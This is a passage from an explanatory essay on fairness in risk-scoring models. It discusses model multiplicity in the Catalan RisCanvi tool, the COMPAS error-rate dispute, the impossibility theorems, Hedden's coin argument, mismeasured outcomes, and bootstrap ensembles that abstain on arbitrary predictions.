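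Both models are very inaccurate, since a constant score of 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25. But better models can have the same problem, because squared error can fall while scores move to the wrong side of the threshold. Du and colleagues propose an extra correction, which makes the average score match the observed frequency among the people for whom a model recommends each action. In the example, nobody recommended for treatment is ill, so their scores fall to 0. Everyone recommended for no treatment is ill, so their scores rise to 1, and every decision is now right.

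Ordinary recalibration can also move people across a threshold. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested three standard methods on nine credit-risk datasets. The methods reduced disagreement when the models were badly calibrated. When the models were already well calibrated, recalibration could fit noise in the small sample used for it and increase disagreement about people with scores near 0.5.

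### Seventy-eight models for one prison system

The worst case allows a lot of disagreement, but real models may disagree far less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses 43 features to estimate the risk that a person will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Prison staff take its risk levels into account in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole.

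Singh and Castillo collected records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned. They trained simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, and kept 78 that were similarly accurate and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. Although the systems gave very different numbers of points to the same features, two systems picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. This agreement rate is the self-consistency measure applied to a fixed set of models.

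They also proved how low this agreement could go. If r of K models misclassify a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Overall agreement is therefore lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the scoring systems before the search for smaller gaps between groups, agreement could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. The models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

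This result is less reassuring about individuals than about pairs of models. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so for about 30% at least one model gave a different answer. The comparable figure that Marx and colleagues found in Broward County was 44%. Singh and Castillo's figure might have been higher if they had searched for a contrary model for each person. Their models also had to meet more conditions, such as never giving a person a lower risk score for a worse value on any feature. Singh and Castillo suggest that such conditions may have increased agreement by ruling out many rival models.

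One proposal for settling the remaining disagreements is to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. This rule classifies someone as a likely recidivist only if all 78 models do. The table compares it with the current tool and with a single scoring system trained without the search for smaller gaps between groups. Balanced accuracy averages the share classified correctly among people who returned to prison and the share among people who didn't.

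| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi model | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single scoring system | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The rule raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2%, but predicting that nobody will return would also be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy hardly changed. The rule mainly replaced false alarms with misses, producing about 200 fewer false alarms and nearly 80 more misses than the single system among the 1,881 people.

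Singh and Castillo say the rule of taking the lowest score from many models worked well because most people don't return to prison and the training data for 2015 to 2018 included only people who did. Both conditions would favour any method that lowers people's scores relative to the threshold, such as using one model with a higher threshold. They compared the rule only with combining the models, choosing one at random for each person, and using the highest score, so the results don't show that it is better than simply being more lenient.

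Their legal argument rests instead on *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should be resolved in the defendant's favour. People in prison usually can't see the scoring rule, let alone find a rival model to support an appeal, so using the lowest score gives them the benefit of such an appeal automatically. Each score also comes from one simple system that staff can explain, although different people may be scored by different systems. However, the outcome depends on how many models the developers collect. Adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it, so somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. Whether an arbitrary prediction wrongs the person it concerns is a separate moral question.

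### When admissions officers saw one of two scores

Disagreement between models affects a person's outcome only if the score affects the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both models used the same features and method, but one was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on early applications from the 2021–22 cycle.

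Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, which showed which tenth of applicants a person fell into. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and their scores differed by about 1.5 points on average across all applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show, and the officers didn't know which model it came from.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on final decisions, and that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But an effect of about one point is still possible, and when only 4% of applicants get in,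 it would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, which some applicants would care about.

If officers had followed the scores closely, larger gaps between the scores should have had larger effects. The admission rates show no such pattern. When the scores were three points apart, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants whose higher score was shown and 1.6% of the others. When they were five points apart, the difference was reversed, with rates of 0.4% and 4.7%. These comparisons use the paper's admission rates because its table reverses the sign of some effects. Very few applicants in these groups were admitted, so the differences may well be due to chance.

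The experiment can't show whether the officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. The university used the score only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, never as a cutoff, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. The choice of model could matter more where a score has more influence. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences.

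## What do fairness metrics measure when outcomes are partly chance?

Auditors usually look for unfairness in a model by comparing its error rates between groups. Those rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the model treats people. Suppose a model gives every defendant exactly the right score. In group A, half the defendants have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.9. In group B, half have a risk of 0.4 and half a risk of 0.6. The base rate is 50% in both groups, each group has 1,000 members, and the court uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone:

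| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, new arrest | 450 | 300 |
| High-risk label, no new arrest | 50 | 200 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 50 | 200 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 450 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Among defendants without a new arrest, those in group B are four times as likely to have a high-risk label. Yet no score is wrong, and no other way of classifying these defendants would make fewer errors. The rates differ because the outcome is close to certain for most people in group A and close to a coin flip for everyone in group B. Irreducible error is 0.09 in group A and 0.24 in group B. (A score can be "right" here even if nobody has a true risk, as long as it matches the rearrest rate among people with the same recorded features.)

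The court can't bring group B's error rates down to 10% with the features it has. It can equalise the rates only by making its predictions for group A worse, for example by reversing 37.5% of group A's classifications at random. Both error rates would then be 40% in both groups, and nobody in group B would be better off.

### What the two sides of the COMPAS dispute measured

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used the same records from Broward County. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of rearrest. Its published counts give these figures:

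| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Positive classifications per 100 rearrests | 114 | 88 |

(The base rates are probably too high because of the data error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* corrected.)

ProPublica took the gap in error rates as evidence of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, on the grounds that precision was similar in the two groups. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest in either group. The Crime and Justice Institute, where Bechtel worked, reported that the three researchers had found no evidence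 of "predictive bias by race". In a rejoinder, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk classifications were right in both groups, but objected that the wrong predictions were mostly false alarms for Black defendants and mostly misses for White defendants.

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, highlighted the comparison in the last row of the table. COMPAS classified more Black defendants as higher-risk than police later rearrested, but fewer White defendants than police later rearrested.

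So the two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which mattered. Northpointe's defence also covered only race. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men labelled high-risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same label. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates follows from equal precision and unequal base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The classifier correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. For each of them, it also produces (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

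FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be in proportion to the odds of the outcome in each group, p/(1 − p). In Broward County, the odds of rearrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

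A court could give up one kind of equality between groups to get another. Chouldechova calculated that if precision stayed at 59% in both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level would require their false negative rate to rise from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ by setting a different threshold for each group.

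*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through such a case with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. Some people in that group are then classified as positive with scores that would be classified as negative in the other group. The extra false positives don't help anyone in the other group.

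Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

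The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score among people without the outcome and y the average among people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the fraction on the left is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction is undefined and prediction is perfect. Similarly, the three conditions can all hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

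Irreducible error therefore keeps the conflict alive. For calibrated scores, the difference y − x equals R² within the group, and substituting this into the equation gives

x = p × (1 − R²)

With base rates of 51% and 39% and an R² of 0.2 in both groups, calibrated scores average 0.41 and 0.31 among people without the outcome. If R² rose to 0.9, the averages would be 0.05 and 0.04, and at an R² of 1 both would be 0. But if irreducible error caps R² at 0.2, a better algorithm can't close the 10-point gap. Nor can making the scores less informative for the group with the lower base rate, because that group's average can't rise above 0.39. To close the gap, the court would have to give up calibration.

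The formula also explains the example with groups A and B, where the base rates are equal. R² is 0.64 in group A and 0.04 in group B, so the average score of people without the outcome is 0.18 in A and 0.48 in B. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a good model may still violate them. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would meet all three here, but it would ignore the features.

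In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) tested the conflict between calibration and equal error rates on the COMPAS data. Two standard methods equalised the error rates, but both lost calibration. Pleiss and colleagues then tried to keep calibration and equalise only the average score of people without a new arrest. Even this was impossible without better underlying predictions.

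### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the criteria that conflict in these theorems are not requirements of fairness, whereas some writers concluded from the theorems that every prediction must be unfair to somebody. Hedden's argument concerns unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to.

Imagine that each person gets a coin at random, with a label that gives the coin's exact chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious rule is to use the number on the label as the score, and to predict heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden's argument has three premises:

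1. If a perfectly fair rule can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The rule of reading the label is perfectly fair.
3. With a suitable distribution of coins, the rule violates every criterion on a list of eleven, except calibration within groups.

It follows that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

Hedden supports the second premise by pointing out that the rule ignores which room a person is in. The label gives the relevant fact and isn't a proxy for the room. No other rule can be expected to predict better.

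The third premise needs only arithmetic. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so that each room has 10 heads and 10 tails:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
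| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
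| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row is one of the ten criteria. The rooms differ on all of them despite having equal base rates, because room A has more clear cases and room B has more people near the threshold. Ian Ayres described this problem, called "infra-marginality", in police searches in 2002. Hedden cites the view that fairness concerns marginal cases, so the least suspicious person police search should be equally suspicious in every group. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin.

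Hedden argues that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions about coins, the rule would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. This is a reply to the objection that such predictions can't be unfair because they have no consequences for anyone. Hedden also rejects the weaker view that violating a criterion always counts somewhat against a rule, even if other considerations outweigh it, because the rule for the coins is, in Hedden's view, perfectly fair and not merely fair on balance.

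### Are people enough like coins?

The best-known reply accepts the argument but denies that it matters much in practice. Hertweck (2023) summarises this reply, written jointly with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, in *People are not coins*. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't repeat a defendant's next two years, so machine learning predicts what one person will do from data about other people. Such predictions may be permissible, for example when they prevent a greater harm, but they raise moral questions that predictions about coins don't. The fairness criteria might still be necessary for such predictions.

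The difference is real, but it is not enough to defend the criteria. Hedden also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use coins. It applies to any behaviour, such as failing to repay a loan, and any model whose scores match each person's probability of that behaviour. People are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates can differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up where, even though the model is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The model could have learned from millions of other people.

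However, this version assumes that each person's score matches their own probability of the outcome. A court can check only whether scores match how often the outcome occurs among people with similar data in its records, and those records may be better for some groups than for others.

Now suppose both rooms have the same mix of coins, half with a 0.1 chance of heads and half with a 0.9 chance. The labels in room A are exact. In room B, somebody has replaced them with the words "high" and "low", using the wrong word for 37.5% of the coins of each kind. A coin marked "high" then has a 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6 chance of heads, and a coin marked "low" has a 0.4 chance. These are the best possible scores for room B, and they are calibrated. The error rates are 10% in room A and 40% in room B, the same as for groups A and B at the start.

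People in room B now have a plausible complaint, because somebody recorded their coins carelessly. But every metric has the same value as it would if room B's coins really had chances of 0.4 and 0.6, and no comparison of predictions with outcomes can distinguish the two cases.

Hedden could answer that the labelling is unfair, not the rule that uses the labels. The paper allows for unfairness elsewhere in a system, including in how people came to have their features. This answer preserves the argument but limits its conclusion to the rule. A court wants to know whether it may detain people based on the whole process, including the records, and showing that the rule is fair doesn't settle that when the records are unfair.

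Hedden acknowledges other differences between rooms and races. Unlike the rooms, race affects people's circumstances and features. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. These differences don't refute the claim that the criteria are not necessary, since a single counterexample is enough to establish it. But they leave open how often a violation in real data is a sign of something wrong.

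### Is calibration necessary?

The coin example gives calibration no support, because its scores equal the true chances by design. Hedden defends calibration with a separate argument. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in one group and a 40% chance in another, anyone who uses the score has to interpret it differently depending on the person's group. Hedden thinks this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

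Others disagree, in opposite directions. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary decisions such as hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) proposes equal predictive values across groups as its single formal criterion of procedural fairness. The coins are a problem for this proposal because "heads" predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. A defender of the criterion has to call the rule discriminatory or explain why the criterion doesn't apply to coins.

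Part of the disagreement is about what "unfair" means. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) uses the word to mean prima facie wrongful discrimination, a narrower meaning than many people give it.

Calibration can also require a model to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. Many people think a fair model should ignore group membership, but Hedden would be inclined to give up that requirement rather than calibration.

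COMPAS raises the same difficulty for men and women. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between any races. A tool that ignores sex may therefore overstate the risk for women, as the rearrest rates in Broward County suggest COMPAS did. But a tool that corrects for this gives men higher scores than women with the same record.

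Even if calibration is necessary, it guarantees very little about decisions based on the scores, as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two talks by Sharad Goel, points out. Suppose a lender has detailed records for everyone but deliberately ignores them for one neighbourhood, where 30% of borrowers default. Giving everyone there a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but if the lender rejects anyone with a score above 0.2, it rejects every reliable borrower in the neighbourhood.

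### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Fairness metrics, like measures of accuracy, treat the recorded outcome as correct. If the record is wrong more often for one group, the metrics can be badly misleading. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 400 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest 320 of the offenders in the first group, 200 in the second, and no innocent people. A tool flags all 800 offenders and no one else.

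An auditor who checks this flawless tool against arrests will find many errors. In the heavily policed group, the tool flagged 80 of the 680 people without an arrest, a false positive rate of 12%. In the other group, it flagged 200 of 800, or 25%. Precision appears to be 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. The auditor would probably conclude that the tool is biased against the group that police watch less.

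A tool with calibrated scores for arrest would appear better but lead to worse decisions. It could give offenders in the heavily policed group a score of 0.8 and offenders in the other group a score of 0.5. These scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but a court using a threshold of 0.6 would detain every offender in the first group and none in the second.

Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people whom the Broward County data count as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the comparisons that ProPublica and Northpointe made could both be misleading. Neither side's data can show whether the rates differ, because the only outcome recorded is arrest.

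*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a similar problem in health care. A widely used algorithm was supposed to identify patients with high medical needs, but its developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. The algorithm favoured White patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

### Who bears the errors

A group's error rate is an average, so it can hide large differences within the group. If two groups both have a false positive rate of 30%, the rate in each could be 50% for men and 10% for women. Adding sex to the comparison would reveal this, but there are far more ways to divide people than any audit can check.

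Even a detailed comparison of error rates doesn't show which individuals a model misclassifies, since models with identical error rates can misclassify different people. The gaps between groups can also change when developers retrain a model.

Differences in criminal record probably don't explain the whole gap in Broward County. Among defendants without a new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. But COMPAS also uses answers about employment, housing and friends, which the adjustment left out.

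Baumann identifies cases in which forcing a model to meet a fairness criterion makes some subgroups significantly worse off. The random reversal in group A is an extreme example. It would turn about 337 correct classifications into errors and correct only about 38 wrong ones, yet error rates would then be equal across groups.

### Separating noise from the model's own errors

If a gap in error rates can come from the world, the records or the model, it would help to know how much each contributes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is irreducible error. Bias and variance are the two parts of learning error: the distance between the typical prediction of many retrained models and the best possible prediction, and the scatter of single models around that typical prediction. The gap between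 two groups is the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance. (For yes-or-no predictions the parts need weights. For example, a model that departs from a wrong majority of retrained models is right, so variance can reduce error.)

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors across them only if it has additional information or does worse than the best possible classifier. In groups A and B, for example, noise alone produces error rates of 10% and 40%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend finding the source of a gap in errors before constraining a model. They consider random corrections unjustifiable in clinical tasks, such as scoring how ill a patient is.

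Chen and colleagues applied the method to US census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The false negative rate was 39% for men and 45% for women, and the false positive rate was 11% for men and 3% for women. As the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, this gap would fall to about 4 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8.

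Better features might help more. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help. If so, this would be a real example of the inexact labels in room B.

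Error rates also differed widely between ethnic groups when a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. Some of these groups were small, though. Only about 570 of the 25,879 patients were Asian, and far fewer of those would have had cancer.

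The method's weak point is estimating noise. In the census data, a technique that compares each person with similar people gave noise estimates of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another technique gave estimates of 0.1% to 4% for men. The two ranges for men do not overlap. Nearly all the estimates were higher for men than for women, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

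Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, compare classifiers with a theoretical limit instead of splitting each group's error. The limit is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given cap on unfairness if its developers knew the full distribution of the data. The paper calls the restriction imposed by this limit "aleatoric discrimination", and an actual classifier's distance from the limit "epistemic discrimination", which better methods could remove.

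For groups A and B, the best accuracy without any fairness constraint is 75%. If error rates must be exactly equal, it falls to 60%, because accuracy for group A can then be no higher than for group B. A classifier that randomly reverses some of group A's classifications reaches this limit. It has no epistemic discrimination by this measure, although many people would think it outrageous.

Wang and colleagues estimated the limit for several datasets, including the census data and COMPAS, and found that the best existing methods for reducing unfairness were already close to it. They cite a survey that found nearly 400 such methods, and they see diminishing returns in developing more for standard datasets. They trained and evaluated the methods on the same records, which removes small-sample error, so in practice the methods would probably fall further short of the limit.

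They then deleted some of the data to test how unequal records would affect the results. They erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in the census data and for White defendants in the COMPAS data. For women and Black defendants, they raised the probability from 10% to 50% and then to 70%. The limit fell as more data went missing, and so did the accuracy of a standard method for equalising error rates.

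This experiment shows why "aleatoric" can be a misleading name. The outcomes were as predictable as before, and only the records had changed. Better records could have reduced this discrimination, even though no algorithm could have removed it from the remaining data.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) also attributes gaps between groups to noise, finite samples and models that are too simple for one group. The noise result is straightforward. If every group must have the same average loss, the overall average loss can't be lower than the lowest possible for the hardest group. The finite-sample result is less convincing as evidence that unfairness is unavoidable. It proves that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of two groups' losses is at least 1/4, which doesn't rule out a ratio of 1, where the losses are equal.

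### The case for keeping the metrics as warning signs

Fairness metrics are still useful if auditors treat a gap as a reason to investigate. Hedden accepts that violating any of the ten criteria may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, for example because a model uses a proxy for race. Auditors can also easily calculate the metrics without a model's formula, which companies often keep secret. ProPublica needed only court and jail records and the scores of 18,610 people, which it got through a public records request.

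An auditor can begin by checking whether the scores account for the gap. If scores are calibrated, a person with score s has a 1 − s chance of not having the outcome. The expected false positive rate is therefore the sum of 1 − s over everyone above the threshold, divided by the sum of 1 − s over the whole group. For group B this gives 200/500, or 40%. If the observed rate were 55%, the scores would be wrong for that group, and the developers could correct them. If it is 40%, the auditor can then ask why the scores in group B are so close together. Learning curves for each group can show whether more records would help, and Chen and colleagues' comparison of occupations shows how to look for missing features.

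A gap in false positive rates can also matter when nothing is wrong with the scores, because errors do harm. Chouldechova considers a court that adds a fixed penalty for defendants with a high-risk label. Among defendants with no new arrest, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months in jail, the gap of 21 percentage points in Broward County would mean an average of 2.6 more months for Black defendants with no new arrest than for white defendants with no new arrest. This would be true whether the gap came from the model, the records or the spread of risk.

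Which gap deserves attention depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that false negatives may matter most when a screening test leads to further review, and false positives when the decision is whether to detain someone. Calibration matters most when a doctor reads the score and sets one threshold for everyone.

Sometimes it is better to keep a model and change the policies around it. Hedden compares this to keeping a rush-hour congestion charge that is hard on poor commuters. A government could exempt them, which would increase traffic, or it could keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a court could keep accurate scores but detain fewer people, or use different thresholds for different groups. Hedden admits that such measures may be politically impossible, and that the people who design a model often have no power to introduce them. In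 some of these cases, it may be right to modify or abandon a model that is fair in itself.

Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. If an audit of the health care algorithm had used costs as the outcome, it might have found nothing wrong, so auditors also need some direct measure of how ill the patients were.

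## How much measured unfairness comes from testing only one trained model?

Auditors usually measure the gap in error rates between groups on a single trained model, but a model trained on a different sample might have had a different gap. To find out how much this matters, Cooper and colleagues trained several million models on the datasets that fairness researchers use most. They conclude that most of these datasets are close to fair once one accounts for how much models vary with the training sample, even before anyone applies a method for making models fairer. Their experiments are good evidence that a single model gives an unreliable measure of the gap, but their conclusion about fairness is much weaker because it depends on an unusual way of calculating error rates.

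### Agreement among 101 models

Researchers can't draw new samples of past defendants at will, so Cooper and colleagues simulated them with a standard technique called the bootstrap. They set aside 20% to 30% of the records as a test set. From the remaining n records they drew n at random, returning each record after drawing it, so some records appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a model on this resampled set and repeated the process, usually until they had 101 models, which all classified the people in the same test set. They repeated the whole procedure for a total of five or ten test sets. They kept every other setting fixed, so differences between models came from the training records.

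If B₀ of B models classify a person as negative and B₁ as positive, the person's self-consistency is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The B models form B(B − 1) ordered pairs, and the two predictions differ in 2B₀B₁ of them. If five models split 4 to 1, for example, the predictions differ in 8 of the 20 pairs, so self-consistency is 0.6.

With 101 models, the most even split possible is 51 to 50, which gives a self-consistency of about 0.495. In their experiments, Cooper and colleagues treat a classification as too arbitrary to use if its self-consistency is below 0.75. To reach that threshold, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree, since a split of 87 to 14 gives 0.759 and a split of 86 to 15 gives 0.745.

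In this version of the Broward County data, which contains 6,167 defendants, the models were 101 random forests, each combining many decision trees. About half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the test defendants, the forests split almost evenly, so the prediction from any one forest was close to a coin flip.

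However, the amount of arbitrariness depended heavily on the method. About 54% of defendants fell below 0.75 with random forests and 63% with single decision trees, but only 23% with logistic regression. Logistic regression was also the most accurate of the three, with an error rate of 33%, compared with 36% to 37% for the forests. The forests correctly classified about 95% of their own training records, so they had probably learned a lot of noise. A court with these records could have avoided much of the arbitrariness, without losing accuracy, by using the simpler logistic regression.

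Arbitrariness can also differ between groups. Cooper and colleagues compared the share of each group that falls below each level of self-consistency. For the forests trained on data about Broward County defendants, the shares of White and non-White defendants differed by 0.7 percentage points on average. On Old Adult, a US census extract used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the shares of men and women differed by 12.7 points, and predictions were less consistent for men. Old Adult was the only dataset with a large difference between groups.

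### An ensemble that can abstain

The traditional remedy for unstable models is Breiman's method of bagging, which trains many models on resampled data and takes a majority vote. But a vote of 51 to 50 is hardly less arbitrary than the prediction of a single model, since two more models could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain:

1. Draw many resampled training sets and train a model on each.
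2. Have every model classify the new person.
3. Calculate self-consistency from the votes.
4. If it is at or above a chosen cutoff, such as 0.75, return the majority's classification. Otherwise abstain, and leave the case to some other process, such as a human decision.

Another version of the method makes each of the 101 voters a majority vote of a smaller ensemble. These voters agree with each other more often, so this version abstains less. With logistic regression on the Broward County data, it abstained for about 4% of defendants, compared with 23% for the simple version. But it made more errors among the people it classified, because it classified more of the hard cases.

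The table shows results for the simple version on three datasets. HMDA contains mortgage applications that lenders report under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the task is to predict whether the lender approved the loan. The figures for single models are averages over all the models, and the ensemble's figures cover only the people it classified. Cooper and colleagues report the gaps in percentage points.

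| | Broward County | Old Adult | HMDA, New York 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Logistic regression | Random forests | Random forests |
| Groups | Non-White / White | Women / men | Hispanic or Latino / others |
| Ensemble abstained | 23% / 22% | 11% / 28% | 34% / 30% |
| Error rate, single models | 33% / 33% | 9% / 21% | 19% / 18% |
| Error rate, ensemble | 28% / 29% | 4% / 11% | 6% / 6% |
| False positive gap, single models | 2.1 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
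| False positive gap, ensemble | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| False negative gap, single models | 2.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| False negative gap, ensemble | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.7 as the false negative gap for single models on HMDA, but according to its appendix that figure belongs to false positives.)

In these figures, the gaps are noticeable in Old Adult, though the ensemble reduces them, and very small in the other two datasets. Across all their datasets, Cooper and colleagues found gaps above 3 points almost only in Old Adult and in one task from newer census data, predicting employment for men and women. Earlier researchers often reported much larger gaps. Cooper and colleagues suspect that those researchers tested only a handful of models and mistook those models' peculiarities for unfairness in the data. They add that methods for reducing unfairness are often unnecessary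 on these datasets, and that the field should recheck experiments based on a few models. They tried to reproduce many well-known experiments but almost always failed because the code was unavailable.

### Shares of the whole group

The gaps look small largely because of the denominator Cooper and colleagues used. They define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people without the outcome, but their published figures don't fit this definition. For non-White defendants and single logistic regressions, they report a false positive rate of 14.7%, a false negative rate of 18.3% and an overall error rate of 33.0%. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the other two, so it should lie between them. Instead it equals their sum, as it would if both kinds of error were divided by everyone in the group.

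The same is true for every dataset in the appendix, apart from rounding, so the published "rates" are shares of the whole group. False positives were 14.7% of all non-White defendants, so they were a larger percentage of those whom police didn't arrest again.

We can calculate the usual false positive and false negative rates from the other published figures. The models classified 45.3% of non-White defendants as positive. Subtracting the false positives and adding the false negatives gives a base rate of 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9%. The false positive rate is 14.7/51.1, or 29%, and the false negative rate is 18.3/48.9, or 37%. For White defendants, the same calculation gives a base rate of 38.9%, which matches the 39% in ProPublica's counts.

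| | Single models | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County, non-White / White: false positive rate | 29% / 21% | 22% / 13% |
| Broward County, non-White / White: false negative rate | 37% / 53% | 34% / 55% |
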